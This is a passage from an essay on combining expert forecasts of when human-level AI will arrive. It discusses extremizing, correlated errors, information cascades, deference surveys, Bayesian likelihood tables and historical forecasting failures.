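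This doesn't affect the median, because equal numbers of people err in each direction. Yet extremizing also improved medians, which puzzled the researchers. They proposed that sensible forecasters hold back because they know they lack some of the evidence. A person whose evidence points strongly to "yes" may say only 70%, in case the evidence she hasn't seen points the other way. This caution makes sense for an individual, but the group's members together have seen much of the evidence each one lacks, so the group's forecast can be more extreme than the average of its members' forecasts.

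The argument depends on the experts having different evidence. In the model Baron and colleagues use, a forecaster who has all the available information has no reason to moderate the forecast, so the right value of a is 1. For some sets of forecasts, they found that the best value was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were much too confident.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) uses a simple example to show that the forecasts alone do not determine how much to extremize. A basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that it is the two-headed coin. The pooled forecast should stay at 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but rise to 4/5 if they watched different flips, because the coin has then landed heads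 twice.

Knowing that the experts' evidence is unrelated may still not be enough. In another of their examples, there are four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. One forecaster learns only that the situation is A or B, and the other learns only that it is A or C. Suppose the event they are forecasting has a 90% chance in A and D and a 10% chance in B and C (these percentages are invented to fit the example). Each forecaster correctly says 50%. Together, though, they have enough information to know that the situation is A and the chance is 90%. No one could work this out by applying a formula to the two 50% forecasts alone. The forecasters would have to tell each other what they had learned.

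The best evidence for extremizing comes from forecasting tournaments, where researchers can compare methods on many questions with known answers. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) compared several ways of correcting and combining forecasts. One method adjusted each person's forecasts for typical over- or underconfidence, then averaged the log odds. It improved the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, by 26.7% over simple averaging. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) developed a rule with a single adjustable parameter and used data from more than 1,300 experts.

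*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), an earlier draft of the information-diversity paper, notes that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters, who are among the most accurate forecasters, often needs little or no extremizing. Members of these teams usually converge on similar forecasts, probably because each already has most of the team's information.

Nobody can find the right value of a for HLMI by trial and error, since HLMI will arrive at most once. Guessing is risky because extremizing greatly changes the tails of a timeline. The 2023 researcher survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. Setting a to 2.5 changes those figures to 3% and 97%. The date for a 50% chance would stay at 2047, but a reader would almost rule out the early hypothesis without having learned anything new about AI. There is little justification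 for a change that large when the experts draw on the same public evidence.

### How much evidence a hundred experts provide

In a simple model, each expert's estimate of the arrival date is the true date plus an error. Assume that the errors average zero over the long run, that they all have the same variance σ² (a measure of their typical size), and that any two experts' errors have the same correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

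The average of n such estimates has an error variance of:

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors were unrelated, the average of m estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the actual panel:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Actual number of experts | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
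| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 | 97 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The last row uses the number of respondents in the 2023 survey, although no one knows the correlation between their errors. If that correlation is r, the effective number of experts can't exceed 1 ÷ r, however many join the panel. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 10. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) describe such limits as "remarkably low" and find that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly.

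Suppose, using invented numbers, that one expert's typical error is 20 years and the correlation r between experts' errors is 0.3. The average of 100 experts then has a typical error of about 11 years, compared with 2 years if their errors were unrelated.

The amount of disagreement on a panel doesn't show how correlated the experts' errors are. If every expert relies on the same mistaken estimate of future computing costs, all their dates may be ten years too early, but the gaps between the dates stay the same. Surveying more researchers narrows the statistical margin of error, but that margin doesn't account for mistakes the whole field shares. Measuring the correlation properly would require a long series of past forecasts by the same people on similar questions with known answers.

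A reader can still use the formula by looking for groups with different sources. A panel of 100 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 counts as 3.3 independent experts. If 50 of them belonged to a second group whose errors were uncorrelated with the first group's, the panel would count as 6.4. The errors of chip engineers and economists will never be entirely uncorrelated, because both groups read some of the same news about AI. But adding a few economists to a panel of engineers probably improves it more than adding many more engineers.

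The effective number also suggests how far to extremize. Suppose the experts all started from even odds before seeing evidence, and their evidence follows bell curves with equal variances and correlations. Then the right value of a for the geometric mean of odds is the effective number. The following results are for ten experts who each give 60%.

| Correlation | Effective number | Probability after extremizing |
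|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |

For the invented forecasts of 10%, 30% and 80%, the same method lowers the combined forecast from 37% to 26% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 16% if they are uncorrelated. A reader who has to guess the correlation should therefore be wary of any single extremized figure, and try a low and a high value to see how much the answer changes.

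### An information cascade, step by step

People who read the same papers at least interpret them separately, but when people copy each other's conclusions, a large group can provide hardly more evidence than its first few members. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this can happen even if everyone reasons correctly and nobody feels any pressure to conform.

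In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt some behaviour. Each has private evidence, called a signal, and sees what the earlier people decided but not their signals. In the version below, each expert instead states whether HLMI will come "soon" or "late". The two answers are equally likely at the start, and each expert's signal is right 70% of the time. An expert who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own signal.

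1. The first expert has only her own signal, so she states what it indicates. Suppose she says "soon".
2. The second expert can work out the first expert's signal from her statement. If his own signal also indicates "soon", he agrees with her. If it indicates "late", the two signals cancel out and he follows his own. In both cases his statement reveals his signal.
3. If both have said "soon", the third expert knows of two signals in favour. Even if her own signal indicates "late", the evidence is two to one against her, so she says "soon".
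4. The fourth expert realises that the third would have said "soon" whatever her signal was. He learns nothing from her statement and is in exactly the position she was in. He says "soon", and so does everyone after him.

If the first two experts disagree, their signals cancel out and the third expert is in the same position as the first. But by the time ten experts have spoken, there is almost a 99% chance that a cascade has begun.

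The first two signals are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. About 15.5% of cascades therefore settle on the wrong answer (0.09 ÷ 0.58), and adding more experts to the line does not correct them.

These numbers depend on how ties are broken. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that an undecided person flips a coin, so the second expert sometimes agrees with the first against his own signal, and about 25% of cascades are wrong.

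When undecided experts follow their own signals, a long unanimous run provides exactly as much evidence as two signals. Each signal favours its answer by 7 to 3, so two of them give a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. Ten independent experts who all said "soon" would give a ratio of about 4,800. A reader who hears ten experts agree, without knowing that they heard each other, could therefore overestimate the strength of the evidence by a factor of almost 900.

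A cascade is also easy to overturn. Its members know that it began with very little evidence, so one convincing public result can make most of them switch at once. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a group whose members see each other's signals as well as their decisions. Each new person adds to that group's shared evidence, so a long enough run of contrary signals will correct an early mistake.

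Discussion of AI timelines lies between these two arrangements. Experts usually give a date or a probability, which conveys more than a choice between "soon" and "late", and many of them publish their reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a later review of the field, describes outcomes ranging from efficient sharing of information to a complete halt in learning. So agreement among experts isn't always a cascade, but a reader who hears only their dates, without reasons, can't rule one out.

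### Whom people deferred to in 2022

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), Sam Clarke suspected that many of the opinions about timelines on the Effective Altruism Forum came from a very small number of people. He worried that forum users were revising their beliefs in response to each other as though everyone had studied the question, when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make them too sure of their dates and too slow to change them.

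A comment under his post gives an example. Around 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability, and said they believed this because many smart people they trusted expected it. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who traced the prediction back to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind. AI did reach that level about a year later, so the people who repeated his forecast were right to trust him, but counting them as a dozen separate forecasts would have been a mistake.

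Clarke then ran a survey to find out whom people deferred to. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports the answers of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites with many readers interested in AI risk. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, the respondents ranked the three people or groups they deferred to most on AI timelines.

The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Both were at least twice as common as any other answer. Cotra had written the "bio anchors" report, which estimates when AI training could match various amounts of computation found in biology. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), each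 about twice as common as anyone further down the list. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

The list shrinks further after allowing for shared assumptions. Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report in one cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo alone in a third. They say other groupings are possible.

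The survey was open to anyone who saw the post about it, and its organisers warn that the respondents are probably not representative even of forum users. People who had worked out their own timelines may have been especially keen to answer. Others may have claimed a view of their own because forum users admire people who have one, and one commenter suggested retitling the survey "Who do people claim to defer to?". Both problems would make the share of independent views look too high. Some of the people named less often may also have been deferring to those named more often, in which case the counts understate deference.

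The results describe two websites four years ago, and the people with the most influence on timelines have very likely changed since. The results also don't show how much the thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys copy each other. But they make it plausible that many forecasts can come from a few sources, and they suggest some questions to ask about those sources.

### Whether copying makes timelines longer or shorter

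People who follow the subject disagree about whether information cascades make stated timelines shorter or longer. The dispute began before forecasts recently shortened, when Cotra's report gave a median around 2050 and many surveyed researchers gave later dates.

One side worried about cascades towards early dates. Some well-connected people in AI safety spoke as if it were obvious that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years, but they had published very few arguments for it. A newcomer who heard this claim often enough might take it for a consensus supported by evidence and repeat it to others.

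The other side thought cascades made timelines longer. They cited an informal poll in which people gave shorter timelines when reporting their independent impressions than when taking other people's opinions into account. They added that the public finds short timelines strange, and that people who expect AI within fifteen years often keep quiet about it or are vague about their reasons, for fear of helping someone build it sooner.

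The poll is weak evidence, but it is the only evidence here that directly measures the effect of deference. If people with short timelines kept quiet, the published average would be later even without any copying.

Deference may not shift forecasts in any consistent direction, because its effect depends on how a person's own view compares with the views around them. It can even shift one person's forecast in both directions at once. In an invented example, a researcher gives HLMI a 5% chance by 2028 and a 60% chance by 2035, while the people she respects give 15% and 40% on average. If she moves halfway towards them, she ends at 10% and 50%. Her median date is now later, but her probability of HLMI by 2028 has doubled. A reader who suspects a cascade would therefore do better to give the opinions less weight, rather than simply adding or subtracting a few years.

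Rejecting someone's views can also spread through a group. Another commenter under Clarke's post described "anti-deference", in which AI safety researchers dismiss a critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and become more confident in early AGI because he doubts it. If a group does this out of habit, its members' opinions depend on each other as much as if they had copied one another, so it would also be a mistake to count them separately.

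### Reporting independent impressions

As a remedy, Clarke suggests that people say where their timelines come from. His examples of good practice include a person who says she put her own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, and another who admits he has no view and doesn't know whom to trust. Anyone who asks for a date should also ask how the person arrived at it.

Forecasters can give two sets of numbers, one for their independent impression and one for their view after considering what others think. Other people can combine the independent impression with impressions from elsewhere without counting anyone twice. For their own decisions, forecasters should normally use the second set, which is likely to be more accurate.

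With answers of this kind, a reader can trace forecasts back to their sources. In a hypothetical group of 20 people, 12 take their date from one report, 5 take theirs from one well-known forecaster, and 3 have worked out their own. The group has at most five separate sources, but an average of the 20 dates would give the report 12 times as much weight as any of the three people who did their own work. The report may deserve more weight if it is much more thorough than their work, but its popularity is only an indirect sign of its quality.

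It can be hard to tell where deference begins. Clarke doesn't count it as deference when someone examines an argument and is convinced by it. One commenter objected that people often think they are responding to a technical argument when they are really trusting the person who made it, who may have left out the counterarguments. Clarke and McCaffary admit that their respondents may have drawn this line in different places.

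Even honest independent impressions have correlated errors. When experts report these impressions, they don't copy each other's forecasts, which removes the worst of the double counting, but a reader still has to allow for the remaining overlap.

### What pooling leaves out

A reader who knows exactly how much evidence the three experts share still can't determine what to believe just by pooling their forecasts of 10%, 30% and 80%. No pooling rule accounts for whether the experts would have given the same forecasts even if the truth were different.

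In the running example, the invented priors give a 55% chance that HLMI arrives by the end of 2046. If the three experts would be just as likely to make these forecasts with HLMI a century away, the reader should stay at 55%, even though the pooling rules give between 30% and 40%.

Suppose the third expert has doubted AI for years and would rarely give a probability as high as 80% unless HLMI were fairly close. If that makes the whole set of forecasts twice as likely when HLMI arrives by 2046 as when it doesn't, the reader's probability should rise from 55% to about 71%. The pooled figures don't change, because the forecasts are the same as before.

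## Stating what each arrival date predicts about expert opinion

To apply Bayes' rule to experts' forecasts, a reader first states how probable each possible pattern of opinion would be under each hypothesis about AI's arrival date. These probabilities are called likelihoods. Two people who see the same disagreement among experts can revise their timelines in opposite directions because they started with different likelihoods.

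### Writing the table before looking at the data

The likelihoods have to describe a particular group at a particular time. For published AI researchers, we can sort the possible opinions into three patterns:

1. Agreement on early: at least three quarters of the researchers put their 50% date for HLMI no later than the end of 2031.
2. A split: neither kind of agreement exists.
3. Agreement on late: at least three quarters put their 50% date after 2046, or say that HLMI will never arrive.

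The 2023 survey found a split by this definition. Among respondents who named a date, the median 50% date was 2043, so at most half chose a date after 2046 and at most half chose one by 2031. The definition is crude, since a panel whose members all expected HLMI in 2040 would also count as split. A reader who thinks such agreement is likely could add a separate column for it.

It's best to write the probabilities before seeing the survey, because people who know that the experts disagree tend to think every hypothesis predicted it. Requiring each row of the table to add up to 100% limits this bias, since anyone who raises the probability that experts disagree must lower the probability of outcomes in which they agree. Most readers already know that AI experts disagree, so they could practise on another technology first, or ask someone who hasn't followed the debate to fill in the table.

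The early row assumes that HLMI arrives in 2030. Filling it in means estimating in how many of a hundred imagined versions of the preceding years three quarters of researchers already expect HLMI by 2031. The estimate depends on when the researchers replied. The newest answers in the AI Impacts series date from December 2024, seven years before the end of 2031, so the table should describe what researchers would have said then, with fewer signs to go on than they have now.

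An entry of 0.55 under "split" means the researchers would be split in 55 of the 100 imagined cases. It doesn't mean that 55% of researchers hold some view, or that HLMI has a 55% chance of arriving early if researchers are split.

### How a split can raise, lower or leave the probability

Suppose expert opinion tracks the truth weakly, so that as HLMI gets closer, more researchers notice but many don't. The following table shows this "weak tracking". All numbers in this section's tables are invented.

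| Hypothesis | Agreement on early | Split | Agreement on late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The researchers are split, so the reader needs only the middle column. The next table multiplies each prior by its likelihood and scales the products to add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a split | Product | Posterior |
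|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.1100 | 24% |
| Middle | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.1925 | 42% |
| Late | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.1575 | 34% |

A split among the researchers raises the probability of the early hypothesis from 20% to 24%, even though most of them may reject it. A split is equally probable under the early and middle hypotheses, so the odds between them stay the same. Both become more probable and the late hypothesis becomes less probable, because researchers would probably have agreed on a late date if HLMI were that far away.

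Another reader thinks HLMI would be hard to miss from a few years away. This reader keeps the middle and late rows but changes the early row to 0.70 for agreement on early, 0.28 for a split and 0.02 for agreement on late. With this "strong tracking", the early product falls to 0.056 and the three products add up to 0.406, so the probability of the early hypothesis drops to 14%. This reader gives the most weight to the lack of agreement on an early date, because researchers probably would have agreed on one if HLMI were close.

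A third reader believes that researchers would say the same things whatever the true date, so this reader gives every hypothesis the same row, such as 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35. Under this "no tracking" assumption, each prior is multiplied by the same number, so the probabilities don't change.

| After observing a split | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tracking | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| Strong tracking | 14% | 47% | 39% |
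| No tracking | 20% | 35% | 45% |

If the middle and late rows stay as they are, a split among researchers raises the probability of the early hypothesis above 20% only if the early row gives a split a probability above about 0.44, which is the average of the other two likelihoods, weighted by their priors. Below that value, a split lowers the probability of the early hypothesis. Readers who disagree about the update can therefore argue about whether the chance of researchers still being split would be above or below 44% if HLMI were going to arrive by the end of 2031.

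The reader can also check a table for mistakes, because the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each survey result, must average to the prior. Under weak tracking, agreement on early would have raised the early hypothesis to 55%, and agreement on late would have lowered it to 5%. Before seeing the survey, the reader should have given agreement on early a probability of 13%, a split 46% and agreement on late 41%. With these weights, the three posteriors average 20%, which matches the prior. Someone who thinks that every possible survey result would support early HLMI has therefore made an error.

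### Yudkowsky's case for no tracking

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which contains probably the best-known argument that every arrival date predicts nearly the same expert opinion. The title alludes to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but five out of eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky thinks people in groups are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps because everyone then knows it is acceptable to leave. He argues that nothing will do the same for AGI before it exists.

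Several of his reasons also imply that expert opinion is poor evidence about the date:

1. Researchers who can't see how to build AGI feel the same whether it is fifty years away or two, and they express this feeling by naming a distant date. The feeling changes only when they see how to do it, which happens very late.
2. The arrival date depends on the people who know the most. Most experts have average knowledge, so their own failure to see a solution reveals little about what the leading project can do.
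3. Tools improve quickly. In 2017 Yudkowsky guessed that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything that the whole field had been able to do with neural networks about five years earlier. But experts judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with today's tools, and it will always feel hard, since employers pay them to do difficult things.
4. Most public forecasts don't come from any model of progress. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident no one could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.
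5. Every sign is open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. Sceptics can say something similar about each new achievement.

If all of this is right, experts would say much the same things ten years before HLMI as three years before it, so disagreement among them would be no evidence about when HLMI will arrive.

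Gwern Branwen's essay *Technology Forecasting* gives another reason to discount experts who see no way forward. Pessimists tend to focus on one route to a technology and judge it blocked, even though any one of several routes would be enough. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success. Someone who considers only one will put the technology's chances at 20%, but the chance that at least one works is 67%.

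Yudkowsky's argument supports nearly identical rows better than exactly identical ones. He allows that shortly before AGI arrives, blatant signs might lead even some sceptics to say it is ten or fifteen years away. He also says that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible "beyond a one- or two-year horizon", so the best-informed people might see AGI coming a year or two ahead. The early hypothesis covers arrivals that close, so its row could differ a little from the others.

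Expert opinion can be evidence even when it is a less clear signal than a fire alarm. In the weak-tracking table, researchers agree on an early date in only 35% of the cases where HLMI arrives early. But such agreement is seven times as probable under the early hypothesis as under the late one, so a reader who observed it should consider early arrival much more likely than before.

Yudkowsky remarks that if we had watched a thousand Earths go through similar events, we could gather statistics on which signs come before AGI. Nobody has such statistics for the tables above. That is a reason to be unsure how much the rows differ, but it doesn't show that they are the same.

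### Replies to the argument

In an older essay, *Will AGI surprise the world?*, former MIRI director Luke Muehlhauser responds to Yudkowsky's prediction that the same people would keep saying the same things after each breakthrough. Muehlhauser instead expects experts' judgement of AGI to improve substantially as more leading scientists treat it as a practical matter rather than a remote one. He still sees a "worryingly non-negligible chance" that AGI will arrive without warning.

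One commenter under his essay believes that once AGI is near, experts will stop giving the usual "15-20 years in the future" and their predictions will converge on a fixed date. This is close to the strong-tracking view, though the commenter offers no evidence for it. Another commenter points out that AI researchers weren't very impressed by Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. If specialists can tell an impressive demonstration from a real advance, their opinions should change when real advances come.

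Katja Grace (2021), who led the researcher surveys, has no firm view on whether there will be a fire alarm for AGI. She disagrees that opinion will stay much the same until AGI arrives, and expects both the evidence and people's response to it to keep developing. She gives the example of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Concern about it began with a few people worried about certain experiments and grew until scientists held a conference at Asilomar, although some of their colleagues opposed them to the end. Similarly, small groups were investigating damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed their hypothesis in 1976.

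In these cases, scientists were recognising a danger, which is only loosely comparable to predicting when something will be invented. But the cases show experts changing their views in response to ambiguous evidence, without waiting for one decisive event, which is what weak tracking would look like.

Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people underreact to risks. If this also affects researchers who privately expect HLMI soon, some of them won't say so in public. In the early row, that would make agreement on an early date less likely and a split more likely, so a reader who thinks this happens has less reason to adopt the strong-tracking numbers.

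The silence at Yudkowsky's conference is weaker evidence than it seems. To answer well, a panellist had to decide what "very confident" meant and search a huge number of possible feats for the least impressive one. People would also be more likely to remember a wrong answer than a right one. Even someone with a good model of AI progress might have hesitated for these reasons. Long-range forecasts also don't always depend on short-range ones. For example, climate scientists can project warming over decades without being able to predict next month's weather.

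How closely expert opinion tracks the arrival date probably depends on how HLMI arrives. Most experts may have no warning if it needs one missing insight, while outsiders can follow the trend if it comes from steady improvement. At least some tracking is more likely because HLMI, by definition, requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. It's hard to see how machines could reach that point without first doing most tasks in public view, although very fast progress could reduce the warning to a year or two.

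### The Wright and Fermi examples

Yudkowsky's best evidence that even insiders can fail to foresee a breakthrough is a pair of stories. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that flight was fifty years away. In 1939, three years before he oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Michael Aird examined both stories in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) and found them less clear than they appear.

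The only evidence for Wright's remark is his own later account. Aviation Quotations, an online collection, traces that account to a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when accepting a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. Aird suggests that Wright may have made the story up, misremembered it, or made the remark out of frustration in 1901 without meaning it as a forecast.

Wright's letters give some support to these doubts. He said in the speech that his mistake had shocked him so much that he had refrained from all prediction ever since. But in January of the same year, he told his friend Octave Chanute, an engineer, that he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). So at least part of the speech was untrue. In May 1900, he had written to Chanute that he had for some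 years been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*). He could still have made a gloomy remark in 1901, but it doesn't seem to have reflected his settled view.

The forecast in the 1908 letter is better evidence because Wright recorded it at the time. He contrasted it with the forecast of three aviators in France, who had predicted two years earlier that France would surpass the Wrights' achievements within three months. They had been much too optimistic. But Wright may have been too pessimistic about his rivals. According to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, the French aviator Henri Farman won a prize that same month for a circular flight of more than a kilometre.

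Farman's flight may not count as an independent solution, because French aviators already knew something about the Wrights' work. A biography of the brothers on the website Dayton History Books says that French belief in a successful flying machine was at its lowest point before Chanute's talk about their experiments greatly revived interest. French opinion had been a poor guide to how close flight was, but it improved once information from insiders became available.

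Yudkowsky is right about Fermi's number, but the number doesn't show that Fermi forecast badly. Aird quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's account, in which Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when someone asked what he meant, said 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, so a single case can't show whether Fermi was overconfident.

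One commenter under Aird's post objected that, whatever number Fermi gave, he was one of the world's leading experts and thought a chain reaction was probably impossible only a few years before he produced one. This is a fair point about how little even Fermi knew, and it supports the view that experts often lack the information they need until late.

Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that useful power from fission, if possible at all, was fifty years away. That would be a much clearer failure, but Yudkowsky admits he did not keep the citation, so the claim deserves no weight unless someone finds a source.

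### Experts who saw a technology coming, and experts who were too early

Some physicists did see nuclear energy coming. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". This annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, who soon afterwards thought of the chain reaction. By August 1939 Szilard had helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. Aird adds that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own nuclear weapons programmes.

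Expert opinion in 1939 was therefore split, and the optimists were right. Most of the world learned about the bomb only when it destroyed Hiroshima, but this was partly because governments had kept the work secret. Physicists outside the programmes might have forecast it quite accurately if they had known what the insiders knew.

Experts have also predicted technologies far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference in 1955 that scientists would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades, but there is still no commercial fusion power plant. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that AI would match human intelligence around 2010. His forecast of computing power was nearly right, but AI had not reached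 that level by then.

Each of these men had expert knowledge, and Moravec also had an explicit model based on good data. Their predictions make it more plausible that experts could agree on an early date when the technology is far away, so they are a reason to increase the first entry in the late row. They don't show that whole fields agreed on such a date.

Suppose a reader changes the late row of the weak-tracking table from 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 to 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. Agreement among researchers on an early date would then raise the probability of the early hypothesis to 41% instead of 55%. A split would still give 24%, because its likelihood has not changed. Past false alarms therefore make early agreement less convincing, but they don't directly affect how a reader should respond to disagreement.

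### Why a list of surprises does not give a likelihood

Lists of failed predictions can't show how often such predictions are wrong, because the entries were chosen for being wrong. One list, in *Business Jet Traveler*, includes Lord Kelvin's 1895 statement that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible and a 1903 *New York Times* editorial that suggested a flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

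Aird makes the same point in terms of Bayes' rule. The evidence is that people looking for failed forecasts found four. This would be almost as likely if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

Suppose experts have made 1,000 serious forecasts about technology, and a diligent searcher can find every failure. If each forecast had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of finding at least four failures would be about 99%. If each had a 99% chance of failing, finding four would be practically certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore very close to 1, and a list of four failures is almost no evidence about which failure rate is right. If the four forecasts had instead been picked at random and all had failed, the ratio would be about 96 million to one in favor of the higher rate.

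To calculate a likelihood for AI timelines, we need to know how often experts called a technology distant when it was about to arrive and how often they did so when it really was distant. In the invented example below, researchers look back at 100 cases and record what most experts said at the time.

| What happened | Most experts said "far off" | Most experts did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology arrived within five years | 8 | 12 | 20 |
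| Technology did not arrive within five years | 72 | 8 | 80 |

In this example, experts said "far off" in 80 of the 100 cases, and the technology arrived within five years in eight of those 80, or 10%. The rate across all 100 cases was 20%, so when experts called a technology distant, a reader should have halved the probability that it was near. Describing only the eight surprises would be accurate but could make experts look blind, because it would omit the other 72 cases, in which the technology did not arrive within five years.

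Repeating the same cases doesn't strengthen the evidence. Aird notes that Yudkowsky, Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all draw on the same small set, probably because they influenced each other or shared a source. He suspects writers reuse these cases because clearer ones are hard to find, but he did not search for others. One commenter objected that any failed forecast is too easy to excuse, and that ordinary expert predictions from the last century would probably look just as unclear under similar scrutiny. If so, anyone who excuses the failures should examine the successes just as strictly.

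Even a selected list of surprising advances can set a useful minimum on how often such surprises happen, if it comes from a small enough group. In a comment under *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Daniel Kokotajlo supposes that there have been only 100 important technological advances and that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons both took almost the whole world by surprise. At least 2% of important advances would then have done so, though the true rate could be much higher.

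Kokotajlo also proposes a better sample, the technologies AI Impacts has studied that made sudden jumps beyond their past trends. AI Impacts chose them for the size of the jump, whether or not experts were surprised. Researchers could look up what experts said before each jump. These technologies would still be more surprising than average, so the sample would probably make experts look worse than they are. To estimate the late row, researchers would also need technologies that people expected but that never arrived.

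### Observations that would separate the hypotheses better

The likelihood of a split among published researchers is between 0.28 and 0.55 in every row of the three tables. The likelihood ratio between any two hypotheses is therefore at most about 2, so observing a split changes the probability of the early hypothesis by only a few percentage points. Stronger evidence would come from opinions that are common if HLMI is near and rare if it is not.

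Agreement among people with access to unreleased systems is a good candidate. If Yudkowsky is right that progress depends on the people who know the most, those people should be the first to see HLMI coming. In 2020 Kokotajlo predicted that AI companies might well be keeping their research secret by the time the most dramatic advances happen. In that case only project members would have advance warning, unless progress was gradual enough for outsiders to follow the trend.

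Suppose the probability that such insiders agree on an early date is 0.80 under the early hypothesis, 0.30 under the middle one and 0.15 under the late one. The probability of the early hypothesis would then rise from 20% to 48% if they agreed and fall to 6% if they didn't. The reader would learn much more from either result than from a split among researchers in general.

This works only if insiders would predict something different if HLMI were far away. They have reasons to sound optimistic, so a more cynical reader might use probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. Agreement among insiders would then raise the probability of the early hypothesis to only 23%, while a lack of agreement would lower it to 10%. A group that nearly always predicts early arrival provides more information when it doesn't.

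It could also be useful to survey many researchers with the question Yudkowsky asked the panel, giving them anonymity and time to think. The survey would ask which feats they are very confident AI will not achieve within two years. If HLMI is close, machines should achieve many of the listed feats within that time, and researchers should find it harder to name new ones each time the survey is repeated. If HLMI is far away, most of the feats should remain out of reach. These predictions could be checked within two years, long before a forecast for 2047.

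The people with the most relevant information could also be asked what they would expect to see next if they were wrong. Someone who expects HLMI by 2031 might name tasks that machines should be doing by 2028, and someone who expects it after 2046 might name tasks that machines shouldn't be doing by then. If both agree in advance on what would count against their forecasts, later results can show whose opinions respond to the evidence. The rows of a likelihood table are supposed to describe this responsiveness.

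## Correcting for who becomes an expert and who answers

Readers hear only from people who chose to enter the field and then chose to answer a survey or speak in public. If people's expectations about AI affect either choice, the opinions readers hear will differ from those of equally well-informed people in general. This selection effect can shift expert forecasts earlier or later, whatever the true date is.

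### Selection into the field

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of young scientists are optimists by temperament who expect technology to advance quickly. If 30% of optimists and 10% of the others go into AI, then of every 1,000 young scientists, 90 optimists and 70 others become AI researchers, so 56% of the field are optimists.

This calculation doesn't depend on when HLMI will arrive, so the field would have the same optimistic majority whether HLMI were five years or a century away. Training might not remove the difference, because temperament can still affect how people judge inconclusive evidence.

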